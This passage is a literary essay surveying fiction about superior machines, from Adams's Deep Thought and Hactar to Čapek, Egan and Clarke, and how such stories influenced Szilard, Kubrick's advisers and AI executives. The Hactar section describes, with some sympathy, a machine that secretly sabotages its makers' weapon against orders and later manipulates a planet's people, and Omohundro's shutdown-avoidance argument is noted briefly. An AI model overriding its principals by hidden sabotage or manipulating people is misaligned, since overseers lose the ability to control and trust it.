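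So the defence that succeeds makes superintelligence physically impossible, much as the Erewhonians tried to prevent it by law. Vinge didn't suggest that the real galaxy offers such protection. When McCauley (2009) raised the subject in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, Vinge called the zones "just a fiction to make these stories possible". *A Finite Future* (2011), a review of the novel's prequel, dismisses the Singularity as "completely kooky" but argues that having to avoid it led Vinge to invent one of the best settings in the genre, as the constraints of verse have led poets to memorable lines.

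### The answer without a question

Douglas Adams, a British comic writer, let his superior machines mix with people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* began as a BBC radio comedy in 1978 and became a novel in 1979. In it, a race of hyperintelligent beings builds a computer called Deep Thought to find the Answer. Before they have finished connecting it, it has deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax from its own existence.

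Deep Thought asks what they want the answer to. "Life! The Universe! Everything!" they reply. It says this is tricky and will take seven and a half million years. Two philosophers burst in and threaten to strike, because a machine that settles such matters will put them out of work. Deep Thought points out that they can make an excellent living in the meantime by disagreeing in public about what the answer will be, and they go away delighted.

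Seven and a half million years later, the builders' descendants gather to hear the answer, which is forty-two. Deep Thought has checked it thoroughly, and tells them the trouble is that they have never known what the question is. They protest that it was the question of life, the universe and everything, but they can't say what that is when Deep Thought asks.

A real question rules out some answers. If someone asks "What is six times seven?", you know what would count as an answer and how to check it. The builders named a subject without asking anything about it, so they can't use Deep Thought's answer or even tell whether it is an answer or a fault in the machine. They have only Deep Thought's word that it checked. Elon Musk has drawn the lesson that framing the question is harder than answering it. But Deep Thought is partly to blame, because it could have told the builders at the start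 that they hadn't asked a question.

A clear question doesn't protect the person who asks it if the machine will do anything to answer it. Bostrom's solar-system calculator is given such a question and kills the person who asked. Deep Thought takes nothing from anyone while it works, so its builders lose only time.

Adams jokes about this too. In the second novel, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), his English hero Arthur Dent asks a spaceship's drinks machine for tea, but it keeps giving him something almost entirely unlike tea. He knows exactly what he wants and explains it at length, from the leaves drying in the sun to the milk in the cup. The machine asks the ship's computer for help, and the computer is so occupied with the problem that it can't defend the ship when an enemy attacks. Arthur survives and eventually finds a silver teapot full of the best tea he has ever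 tasted, with a note telling him to wait.

### The Earth as a computer

Deep Thought can't work out the question, but it offers to design a greater computer that can. This computer is the Earth, which is so complex that living things form part of it, and its program will run for ten million years. Its owners visit in the form of white mice and let scientists believe they are the ones running the experiments. Five minutes before the program ends, the Vogons, a species of bad-tempered officials, demolish the planet to make way for a hyperspace bypass.

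For humanity, the demolition of Earth is a "bang" in Bostrom's sense, since only two people seem to have survived. The Vogons feel no hatred and are following a plan that has been on display for fifty years, four light years away. In the second novel, we learn that a group of psychiatrists arranged the demolition because they feared that people who knew the meaning of life would no longer need them. The philosophers have the same worry, but Deep Thought shows them how to make a living while it works out the answer.

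The mice have spent seventeen and a half million years on the project. They offer to buy Arthur's brain, hoping that it holds part of the program. When he refuses and escapes, they make up a question instead. They choose "How many roads must a man walk down?", which fits the answer forty-two well enough for a chat show, and nobody can tell them it's wrong because nobody knows the real question.

Arthur, stranded on prehistoric Earth, later tries to extract the question from his own mind by drawing letters at random from a home-made Scrabble set. They spell out a request to multiply six by nine, which makes 54 rather than 42. Readers have pointed out that 54 is written "42" in base 13 (4 × 13 + 2 = 54), but Adams denied writing jokes in base 13. The simpler explanation in the story is that a shipload of hairdressers and management consultants from another planet crash-landed on Earth and displaced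 its original people, which spoiled the program. In the third novel, a man who has told the whole truth about everything says that the question and its answer can never both be known in the same universe.

People consult a superior mind to avoid doing the thinking themselves. Deep Thought's builders find that they can't use its answer until they understand what they were asking, and working that out is most of the thinking they had hoped to avoid. It also takes them longer than getting the answer did.

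### A brain the size of a planet

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Arthur travels with Marvin, a robot who has "a brain the size of a planet". His companions use him to open doors, pick up pieces of paper and escort visitors to the bridge. The Sirius Cybernetics Corporation built him as a prototype for machines with human personalities, and he is deeply depressed. The company's automatic doors are happier, and sigh with pleasure whenever somebody walks through. Its lifts can see a little way into the future, so they arrive before anyone calls them, but many find going up and down so tedious that they sulk in basements.

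Sirius Cybernetics could have built doors and lifts without feelings, like the machines in the Culture's factories. Instead, it gives minds to machines that don't need them and makes minds do jobs they can't bear. Marvin's misery is funny partly because he complains so much, but his complaints about the work are justified.

In the second novel, Marvin mentions that he can read the great question, which is printed in Arthur's brainwaves. He adds that he doesn't suppose the others will be interested. Zaphod Beeblebrox, a former President of the Galaxy, says Marvin is making it up. Marvin could end the search, but the others are so used to ignoring him that they don't ask what the question is.

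The other characters find Marvin boring and never try to understand him, so they haven't run into Vinge's wall. A superior mind is useful only if people consult it and can tell good advice from bad, and Marvin's manner puts them off doing either. That manner is also the only part of him Adams has to write convincingly, and a comic writer knows how a depressed person talks. The robot's intellect appears only in boasts, results and jokes. In *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982), he offers to prove to a talking mattress that he is thirty billion times cleverer than it is, and tells it to think of a number. The mattress says "Five," and Marvin replies "Wrong." The reader can't tell why five was wrong, just as the people who waited for forty-two couldn't make sense of that answer.

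### The bomb that didn't work

Hactar, in the same novel, is the only machine in the series whose makers give him a job worthy of his powers. His makers, a warlike species, order him to build the ultimate weapon. When he asks what they mean by "ultimate", they tell him to look it up in a dictionary. He designs a small bomb that would connect the cores of all the major stars and destroy the universe. His makers try to use it on an enemy's ammunition dump, but it fails to go off.

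Hactar explains that he put the fault in the bomb on purpose. He had concluded that no possible result of leaving it unexploded could be worse than the certain result of exploding it. He hopes they will agree when they have thought it over, but they pulverise him.

Hactar's reasoning is hard to fault. If exploding the bomb would destroy everything, any outcome of the war is better, so nobody needs to estimate how the war will go. With Hactar's judgement, the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* would have refused to go off. Adams links this judgement to Hactar's design. Each of his particles carries the pattern of the whole, as his makers believed happens in a living brain. This let him think more flexibly and, it seems, be shocked.

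Hactar survives as a cloud of dust around the planet Krikkit, with his powers much reduced, because each particle carries the whole pattern. Over an immense time he comes to regret failing at the task he was made for. The dust hides the stars, so the people of Krikkit have never seen one. Hactar builds a fake spaceship, lets it crash on the planet, and nudges them into wanting to destroy everything outside. Then he helps them build the bomb. Trillian, the other human survivor, works out that somebody must be behind it, because people clever enough to make such a weapon could not be stupid enough to miss that it would kill them too. Arthur later almost destroys the universe with a working version disguised as a cricket ball, but fails because he trips.

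Hactar's freedom from control lets him save everyone and later lets him try to kill them. A machine that obeys every order is as dangerous as the people who command it, while one that overrules them is safe only as long as its own judgement stays good. Hactar's makers couldn't tell beforehand which orders he would sabotage, and they punished him for the sabotage that saved everyone.

### Golem's lectures

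Stanisław Lem, a Polish writer, did what Campbell thought impossible and let a superintelligence speak at length. *Golem XIV*, which he published in part in 1973 and complete in 1981, is presented as a volume of lectures by an American military computer, with a foreword dated 2027 and an afterword dated 2047. The Pentagon builds Golem to plan wars. As its intelligence grows past the human level, it finds the military's requirements logically inconsistent and loses interest in them. It postpones its further growth so that it can still talk to people, and it lectures to scientists.

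Golem lectures about human beings and itself. It argues that people are useful to evolution only as carriers of a genetic code, and that they must give up being human as they know it to become much more intelligent. It describes intelligence as a series of levels with barriers between them, and places itself well below another computer, Honest Annie, which has already stopped communicating. The editor of the lectures hopes to add Golem's replies to yes-or-no questions, but Golem suddenly falls silent as well, and nobody knows why.

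Lem said that Golem shares only curiosity with people. This makes Golem stranger than the lonely Mike or the depressed Marvin, but it also removes the charm that makes readers forgive them. Golem's ideas are very good, but they are still Lem's, and a reader can follow them and disagree. Lem's excuse is that Golem is simplifying for its audience, as somebody would for Mark Twain. The excuse works for a few lectures, but readers would stop believing in Golem if it talked for years without saying anything that Lem couldn't have thought of, so it helps the book that Golem stops.

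### Living beside a mind nobody understands

Lem's lectures are the boldest of these devices and the easiest to fault, because every sentence is a sample of the mind he claims to be showing. Silence avoids that risk, but a writer can use it only after the machine has said enough for readers to miss it, as Heinlein did with Mike. Vinge keeps the superior minds at a distance so that he can write about people, but he has to invent new physics to do it. Comedy suits the problem best, because Adams needs readers to believe only that people would make fools of themselves in front of a superior mind. "Forty-two" would be a feeble line in a serious novel about a superintelligence, but Adams needs no superhuman insight to use it as a joke about the people waiting for the answer.

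This suggests a reply to Vinge. A story can show how people live beside a superior mind without showing what it thinks, just as a truthful story about a dog's life in a human household need not mention what its owner does at the office. Vinge partly accepted this. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview with Blaschke, he said that writers often keep superhuman minds offstage so that they "can still have a story about human-size characters". He had also tried writing from the lesser mind's point of view. In "The Peddler's Apprentice", which he wrote with Joan Vinge, readers see the Singularity "through the eyes of a primitive", as The Alexandrian puts it.

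But whether a dog sleeps on the bed or lives on a chain depends on its owner, and a writer who had no idea how people treat dogs could not say which was more likely. If nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, nobody can foresee how people would live beside one. Williamson's humanoids, Colossus and the Culture's Minds give people three very different lives, and each writer chose what his machines wanted. Readers know people, so they can judge whether people would behave as they do in the Culture, but they have much less basis for judging whether the Minds would be kind.

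Vinge's wall may also be less opaque than he made it sound. People can predict some things about a machine without following its thoughts. Deep Blue's opponents could foresee the result, and Omohundro argued that most goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. Trillian finds Hactar by noticing something that the people of Krikkit could not have done alone. People are also not quite like goldfish, because they can check a proof they could never have found if somebody breaks it into small enough steps. That helps only with things that break into such steps, and only if the machine will explain them. Vinge named Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as probably the most courageous attempt to follow events into the Singularity, from about the 2010s to the 2070s, and Stross told readers that by the end he was no longer seriously claiming the future would look like that.

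One of Vinge's own novels is the best case against his pessimism. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people who spent centuries in suspended time emerge to find the Earth empty. Everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century, and the survivors argue about whether this was an existential catastrophe, in which humanity died, or an existential reward, in which it became something greater. Vinge never settles the question, and he doesn't need to, because the book is a detective story about which of the survivors committed a murder.

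## What is left of human identity when something else is superior?

None of the survivors in *Marooned in Realtime* saw what became of humanity. Other writers have shown humanity's fate in full, but readers still disagree about whether it was an extinction, partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask which beings count as one of us, some ask what people would do all day if something else did everything better, and others ask whether we have survived if our descendants or copies are nothing like us. A reader may feel sure about one of these questions and have no idea about the others.

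### Who counts as one of us?

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its Robots are manufactured workers with skin, flesh and bones, and most of the action takes place on the island where a company makes them. Harry Domin, who runs the factory, wants to free people from drudgery and turn all mankind into an aristocracy. But European governments have taught Robots to fight, and the Robots revolt. On the last day, Domin and his colleagues are under siege and argue about whose fault it is.

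Dr Gall blames himself because he altered a few hundred Robots at the request of Domin's wife Helena, who thought that Robots could not hate people if they were a little more human. Busman, who handles the money, dismisses this explanation because he calculates that only one Robot in a million was altered. He blames the number of Robots, which the company kept making because customers kept ordering them. But Gall could still be at fault, since a few hundred leaders would be enough for an army of millions. Alquist, a builder, blames everyone there for pursuing profit and progress.

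Humanity is already dying out before the Robots attack. Women have stopped having children, and Helena thinks this is because the world no longer needs human labor. She burns both copies of the formula for making Robots, hoping to close the factory. This deprives the besieged humans of the one thing they could have traded for their lives, and it dooms the Robots too. In the epilogue, eight million Robots have died in a year, and the survivors expect none to be left within twenty years.

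The Robots spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. When he asks why they killed the others, their leader, Radius, tells him, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." Alquist has a different idea of what makes someone human. He finds two young Robots, Primus and another Helena, laughing together, and says he will dissect her. Primus threatens to kill him, and then each Robot offers to die in the other's place. Alquist lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve.

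Čapek gives little sign that these two can have children, and the Robots say that their makers left them sterile. Alquist has been alone for a year, praying for any kind of life to go on, so he has a strong motive to see what he hopes for. Primus does not fit only the kinder idea of humanity, since his first response is to threaten murder. English readers also have reason to be careful with the ending, because according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, the first translator, Paul Selver, toned it down and merged two of the Robots into one. Čapek thought critics made too much of the machines, and Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

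Alquist improvises his test, which is a threat. In Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the police use a standard test and kill whoever fails it. After a nuclear war, most animals are dead and people cherish the few that are left. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter, describes small cruelties to a suspect, such as a gift of a calfskin wallet, while his instruments measure blushing and tiny eye movements. An android can say the right thing, but its physical reaction comes too late. Deckard catches Rachael Rosen when he remarks that his briefcase is made of human baby hide and her reaction, though correct, is a fraction of a second late.

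The police can also identify an android from its bone marrow. But the kind of marrow someone has is a poor reason for killing them, so the empathy test also supplies a justification. Dick undermines that justification when Deckard's superior warns him that some psychiatric patients would fail the test, and that the police would discover their mistake only after killing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police tested a million people, six of them androids, and that the test caught all six but wrongly failed one human in 10,000. The police would kill about a hundred humans and six androids, so roughly 94 per cent of the dead would be human. Testing only suspects, as Deckard does, makes this much less likely, but it doesn't protect a patient whom somebody suspects because he seems cold.

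Phil Resch, another bounty hunter, enjoys killing androids and passes the test. Deckard passes too, but discovers that he has begun to feel for some of the androids he kills. Nobody had thought to test for this, and it makes him worse at his job. Dick also shows that the androids can be cruel. One cuts the legs off a spider to see how many it needs, while John Isidore, whom the law classes as too damaged by radiation to emigrate, watches in misery. So the test measures something real, but some people lack it, and those who have the most of it may rank lowest in society.

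*Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film of the novel, instead blurs the boundary by letting the androids, now called replicants, develop feelings. Their makers foresaw that this might happen after a few years, so they limited the replicants' lifespan to four. Once replicants have feelings, only their early death distinguishes them from humans. Roy Batty, the replicants' leader, has killed several people, including the man who designed him, but in his last minutes he pulls Deckard back from a fatal fall. Later versions of the film hint that Deckard may be a replicant himself. If he is, he has been killing his own kind for people who would kill him too, and the film's human characters look even worse beside Roy.

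### What is there left to do?

People who pass every test of humanity may still find that they are not needed. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined that such people would keep busy. Vashti, who lives alone in an underground room, knows several thousand people, gives ten-minute lectures on music and collects "ideas". She does almost nothing with her body. When a man on an airship drops his copy of the Machine's handbook, he feels the muscles of his arm to see how they failed him, and everyone walks on without picking up the book. The authorities kill babies who look likely to be strong, reasoning that an athlete would be unhappy living this way.

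The Machine in Forster's "The Machine Stops" has no superior mind, and in theory people are still in charge of it. But each worker knows only his own part, and the better he knows it, the less he understands his neighbour's. When the music develops odd gasping noises, Vashti complains to one committee, which promises to pass her complaint to another. Then the bath water starts to stink and the fruit goes mouldy. People grumble but get used to each fault, so they learn to ignore the only warnings they have. They can't get used to going without sleep, though, and they nearly riot when the beds stop appearing. The committee then admits that the apparatus that repairs the Machine itself needs repair. The writer in Butler's Erewhon predicted that humanity would die out within six weeks without machines, but many of Forster's people die as soon as the Machine's hum stops, because they have never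 heard silence.

Vashti's son Kuno, who had once trained his muscles and climbed out to the surface, dies beside her. He says that people are living up there and that one woman tried to help him, but Forster gives no other evidence of them. If Kuno is right, humanity still has a future, and it would have been a greater catastrophe if the Machine had kept running and people had grown weaker inside it for ever. If he imagined the woman, as his mother believed at the time, humanity is probably going extinct.

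Vashti is often irritable but seldom doubts that her life is worth living. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and put online in 2002, people have a machine that works much better than hers, and they are miserable. A programmer called Lawrence builds a computer that follows a version of Asimov's laws. It finds a way to rewrite physical reality, abolishes death and gives people nearly anything they ask for. Caroline, whom it rescued from her deathbed, has everything "except the sense that her life has meaning". Six centuries later she competes at dying, using a "Death Contract" in which the computer agrees not to rescue her until the instant of death, however much pain she is in, and then restores her.

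In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams explains why he thinks people would end up like this. He argues that happiness is a state while life is a process, and that people enjoy solving a puzzle because doing it changes them. He had sat in casinos with card counters who could barely hide their boredom as they won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, because they knew they would come out ahead in the end. But a bored card counter can learn the piano, so Williams needs to show that an immortal would eventually run out of things to learn.

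Williams argues that anyone who keeps growing must also shrink now and then, or run out of room. In his novel, the computer finds that the universe can hold about 10⁸¹ bits. A single mind that started at 10¹⁵ bits and doubled every century would fill the universe in about 22,000 years. But if it added 10¹⁵ bits each century instead, it would have room for about 10⁶⁶ centuries. So immortality alone doesn't force anyone to stop growing. Williams suggests gradual forgetting as a remedy, though he thinks people would hate it.

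Caroline's remedy is to destroy the paradise. She learns that the computer wiped out distant alien life because it might threaten humans, and she and Lawrence find a way to make it undo what it did. They wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people, where they struggle to survive and raise a family. Williams thinks another day is worth working for once they can't be sure of having it. That may be true for the two of them, but everyone else is gone, including the people who were content. Williams also suggests that the pair may still be inside the machine, which has learned that people need hardship and is providing it. If so, the hardship helps Caroline only as long as she doesn't know where it comes from.

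Critics who call the people of the Culture pets would say the same of Caroline in paradise. The main difference is that she objects to her situation. A machine could change her until she no longer objected, but Williams doubts that she would then still be human, or even alive. Some characters in the novel rewire themselves for constant pleasure, and he regards them as no longer existing.

### Would a successor be us?

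Čapek wrote another play, *The Makropulos Affair* (1922), about a singer who has lived for more than three hundred years and no longer cares about anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams used her in 1973 to argue that nobody has good reason to want to live for ever. If your character stays the same, he argued, you eventually exhaust everything that could interest you. If it changes enough to avoid this, the person who goes on living may have so little in common with you that you have no reason to look forward to that life.

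In *Permutation City* (1994), by the Australian novelist Greg Egan, a character takes the second way out and enjoys it. Rich people in the novel have "Copies" made, computer programs that reproduce a scanned brain and so think and remember as its owner did. One poorer Copy, who calls himself Peer, ends up with unlimited time. He lets a program outside his mind choose him a new passion at random intervals. He has turned more than 160,000 table legs on a lathe and can imagine nothing better than making more. Before that he loved mathematics, and before that he wrote comic operas.

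Peer has escaped boredom without hurting anyone. But he would be just as happy if the program had made him love counting grains of sand, and the man the humanoids operated on was happy too. Peer at least chose the arrangement. How much that choice matters depends on whether his earlier self would have wanted the later ones to exist, and Peer doesn't seem to think he owes that earlier self anything.

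A Copy also raises the simpler doubt of whether it is the same person as the original. Paul Durham, another character in the novel, scans himself for an experiment and wakes up as the Copy. He wants to shut himself down, as his earlier Copies did, but finds that the original Durham has disabled the option. The two men have the same memories, yet within minutes they want opposite things. The philosopher Derek Parfit used imaginary cases like this to argue that being numerically the same person matters less than people think, and that it is enough for someone to continue your memories, intentions and character. On his view, a Copy gives a dying man nearly everything he wanted from survival. The man could object that he is still dying after the scan.

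In *Diaspora* (1997), Egan applied the problem to whole populations. By the thirtieth century most people are software. Others, called fleshers, keep biological bodies but have altered their genes in so many ways that some groups can't talk to one another, and one has given up language altogether. Bridgers alter themselves to fill the gaps between groups, so that everyone has neighbours close enough to understand. Each difference between neighbours is a small change that almost anyone would call growth, but the groups furthest apart have hardly anything in common. When a burst of gamma rays from colliding neutron stars ruins the Earth's biosphere, some fleshers escape by becoming software, and others would rather die.

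Egan's characters can usually refuse to change, but the children in Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) can't. Alien Overlords take control of the Earth without a war and bring peace, prosperity and leisure. About a century later, a small boy starts dreaming of other planets, and soon nearly every child under ten is changing in the same way. The children stop recognising their parents, merge into a single mind and gain power over matter. No more human children will follow them. Some of the parents kill themselves, and the rest grow old. The children then join the Overmind, a vast intelligence without a body, and consume the Earth as they leave. Jan Rodricks, the last man alive, stays to describe the planet's end to the Overlords, who serve the Overmind but can never join it.

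Clarke returned to the idea in *2001*. Beyond Jupiter, Bowman passes through a tunnel of light, grows old in a strange bedroom and becomes a glowing baby floating above the Earth. Kubrick told Gelmis that Bowman comes back as an enhanced being, ready for the next leap in human evolution. Only one man has changed, though, and billions of unchanged people live below him. In Clarke's novel the Star Child sets off a nuclear weapon in orbit, reflects that he is master of the world, and isn't sure what to do with it. This may be the start of humanity's growth, but people have also lost control of their future to someone who has only just gained his power.

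### Extinction, survival or growth?

A reader who cares about the human species will judge these endings differently from one who cares about the particular people in them, or about what those people loved.

| Story | The species | The persons | What they cared about |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Extinction | All dead except Alquist | Survival, if two Robots in love are enough |
| *The Machine Stops* | Survival, if Kuno is right | Death for everyone underground | Survival among the people outside |
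| *Prime Intellect*, before Caroline ends it | Survival | Survival without end | Most wishes granted, but purpose lost |
| *Permutation City* | Survival, alongside the Copies | Survival, if a Copy is the same person | Whatever the Copy decides to care about |
| *Diaspora* | Extinction, if only flesh counts | Survival for those who became software, on the same condition | Growth in curiosity, friendship and mathematics |
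| *Childhood's End* | Extinction | The parents die, and the children may no longer be separate persons | Nobody can tell |
| *2001* | Survival so far | Growth for Bowman, if he is still Bowman | Nobody can tell |

*Childhood's End* divides people most sharply. Those who see its ending as the greatest possible reward can point out that nobody mourns the apes who turned into us, although an ape who valued its own kind might have. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and parents don't usually count it as a loss when their children surpass them. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also leaves room for this view, because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to our species. In the novel, the Overlords envy the races they have watched join the Overmind.

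*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, objects that Bostrom in effect makes it a moral duty for people to enhance themselves with technology. Grba also complains that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that makes no major technological progress. He has a point, since Bostrom would call that society a crunch if it could never develop further. But Bostrom doesn't welcome every successor to humanity, because he counts one that keeps little of what people value as a shriek or a whimper. Clarke never shows what the Overmind is like inside, so we can't tell whether *Childhood's End* depicts either.

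The opposite view is that the change is itself a loss, even if the result is better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep something valuable even when they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Few parents would swap their child for a cleverer one. The parents in *Childhood's End* lose their children, and it doesn't comfort them that the universe has gained a greater mind. Moravec's comparison also fits the novel less well than it first appears to, because ordinary children learn from their parents, argue with them and pass on some of their habits, while the novel's children take nothing with them that their parents would recognise.

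Cohen's argument is only a reason for reluctance, and he allowed that a big enough improvement could outweigh it. The argument is also weaker when people choose the change, take it in steps and can stop. The bridgers in *Diaspora* meet those conditions and the children in Clarke's *Childhood's End* meet none of them, so it is reasonable to call the first change growth and the second a catastrophe, even if the Overmind is the greater mind. Clarke may have had doubts too, since the novel's first edition carried a note saying that the opinions in it were not the author's.

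Even people who choose every step may not want to go on for ever. At the end of *Diaspora*, two software citizens, Paolo and Yatima, have searched a vast series of universes for an older civilisation and found only what it left behind. Paolo has done all he wanted to do and ends his life. Yatima goes back to studying mathematics.

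## Have the stories influenced the people who build the technology?

Several scientists and engineers who have built powerful technology name a novel or film that mattered to them. Some have only borrowed a name from a book, which is weak evidence that it influenced their work. Others say a story inspired them, but people can misremember what influenced them, and executives have reason to mention books that make them look good. Records made at the time are much better evidence when they connect a story to something its reader did, but such records are rare.

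### Wells and the chain reaction

The best-documented example is the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the novel, a scientist learns in 1933 how to release the energy inside atoms. By the 1950s atomic engines have put millions of people out of work, and a world war begins that nearly ruins civilisation. Airmen drop atomic bombs by hand, and the bombs keep exploding for weeks, until nearly two hundred places are burning. The surviving rulers meet at Brissago, a village in the Alps, and most of them willingly hand over their powers to a world government. Heinlein's Manning, by contrast, could get a similar monopoly on weapons only by threatening everyone. After the war in Wells's novel, atomic energy makes civilisation rich.

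Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. He found the war vivid and the world government rather utopian, and he later recalled that he had not asked himself whether any of it could happen. In September 1933, by then a refugee in London, he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called talk of atomic power "moonshine". As he crossed a street, he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an atom split when it absorbed a neutron, one of the particles in atomic nuclei, and released two, each of those could split another atom. The number of neutrons would then double at every step. After 80 steps there would be 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, and he wrongly suspected beryllium.

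By Szilard's own account, Wells did not give him the idea. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* describes other motives. Szilard tended to take remarks like Rutherford's as a challenge, and he had been thinking about atomic energy as a way to travel into space. That interest came from Otto Mandl, a timber merchant who had brought Wells's books to German readers. Mandl believed people would keep fighting wars until they had something equally heroic to do, such as leaving the Earth.

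Wells did give Szilard a picture of what a chain reaction could lead to. In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the process, and he recalled that he wanted to keep it secret because he had read Wells. The only way to do that was to give the patent to the government, so he assigned it to the Admiralty. Reading Wells doesn't explain why Szilard wanted a patent in the first place. According to a 2014 interview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, physicists of his generation had begun to use patents to control their work and return the profits to science, and Szilard already filed many of them.

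A letter confirms that Szilard was thinking about the novel at the time. On 17 March 1934 he sent some pages of it to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of Britain's General Electric Company. He wrote in the letter (General Electric Company correspondence, 1934) that all this was of course moonshine, but that the writers' forecast of the industrial uses of physics might prove more accurate than the scientists'. That July the company turned down an invention of his for making radioactive substances because it saw nothing new in it and doubted its practical value.

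The letter is weaker evidence that Wells influenced Szilard's decision to keep his patent secret. Szilard recommended the pages on the new source of energy and called the rest of the book, which includes the war, rather boring. But he was hoping to interest an industrialist, so he had little reason to mention bombs. The decision itself is documented, but only Szilard's recollection connects it to Wells.

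In December 1938, having found no element that worked, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium, and he sent a telegram to keep it. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled that everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". He wanted physicists in America, Britain and France to publish nothing about whether uranium gave off the extra neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi told him that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

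Fermi thought being cautious meant playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would happen and preparing for it. Szilard lost the argument about secrecy when a French team published its results and Columbia then did the same. That summer he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible, an early step towards the American bomb.

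Wells dedicated the novel to a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy and acknowledged that long passages came from it. Szilard could have learned from Soddy that atoms held enormous energy, but Wells added the burning cities, which were the part relevant to Szilard's secrecy.

### The scientists who advised Kubrick

Film-makers also consult scientists. The BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces a memo of September 1965 in which Kubrick asked for somebody to "advise on dialogue and jargon" for the computer scenes in *2001*. He wanted someone forward-looking, and wondered whether IBM could lend him one. In another memo, in August 1966, he asked whether IBM knew that one of the film's main themes was "a psychotic computer", since he didn't want the company to feel swindled. Kubrick wanted experts to make HAL sound right, and there is no sign in the memos that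 an expert suggested HAL's breakdown.

I. J. Good was one of the scientists Kubrick consulted, but nobody seems to have recorded what Good told him. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, infers that his paper on the ultraintelligent machine made him the obvious person to ask. Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, has published two accounts that differ slightly. *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood briefly in 1967 to advise on scientific issues, whereas a library post puts the work before his move to America that year. Kubrick was making the film in England, where Good lived, so the library's version is more likely. According to the same post, HAL "presumably" owed much to Good, but this is a guess.

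Good's paper came from research. He told the statistician D. L. Banks in an interview that he was prompted to write it by the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network he had evaluated for IBM, and by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb. He had already written the paper when he advised on the film, so his ideas about superintelligence did not come from the film, though they may have influenced it.

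Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence and taught at MIT, gave a clearer account when the computer scientist David Stork interviewed him for the book *HAL's Legacy* (1997). He said Kubrick had shown him a colourful set for HAL's interior and asked whether a computer would look like that in 2001. Minsky thought it would be plainer, with rows of small black boxes, and Kubrick had the set rebuilt. Minsky also recalled that Kubrick wouldn't tell him what HAL was going to do. If he remembered correctly, he changed how HAL looked but had no part in the plot.

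Clarke cited both Minsky and Good in the novel to explain how HAL can think, as the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes. In Clarke's invented history, the two men show in the 1980s how neural networks can grow by themselves, much as a brain develops. Their names make HAL more believable, but we can't infer from them whether either man thought such a machine would turn on its crew.

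### What the heads of AI companies say they read

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok takes its name from Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961), in which a human raised by Martians brings their word "grok" to Earth. It literally means "drink" but also means to understand something so completely that you become part of it. Musk's company xAI announced the chatbot in November 2023 and said it had modelled Grok on Adams's *Guide*, to answer almost anything and even suggest what to ask. It also promised wit and a rebellious streak. In Adams's stories, the *Guide* is an electronic reference book that is full of errors but outsells a more respectable rival, partly because it costs less and has "Don't Panic" on the cover. The *Guide* helps to explain Grok's jokes, but any company would want its chatbot to answer almost anything.

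Musk also admires Iain M. Banks. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects what he and other executives say about Banks's Culture novels. Musk called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" and named the company that manages his private affairs Excession. The paper also reports that he named two rockets after ships in *Excession*, but these are floating platforms on which rockets land, and their names, such as *Of Course I Still Love You*, come from *The Player of Games*. Someone could choose names like these without having read either novel carefully.

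Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls Iain M. Banks's Culture books "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. We can tell from this where he hopes AI will lead, but not whether the novels changed any of DeepMind's research. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta picked *The Player of Games* for a public reading list in 2015. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" while discussing Amazon's plan to film the Culture series, so he had a commercial reason to praise him.

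Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took the title of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. The poem imagines people free from labour and back among the animals, while machines watch over them all, and readers disagree about how sincerely Brautigan meant it. In the essay Amodei warns against discussing AI in a "sci-fi" tone, because he thinks it makes people take the subject less seriously. Near the end, however, he argues that Gurgeh's victory in *The Player of Games* shows that the Culture's values can win even in a contest that a ruthless empire designed.

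Amodei doesn't mention that a machine working for the Culture's secret service blackmailed Gurgeh into playing. A reader who remembers this may wonder whether the Culture won because it was more decent or because it was more cunning. Still, Amodei argues for fairness and cooperation on other grounds and uses Banks's novel only as an illustration.

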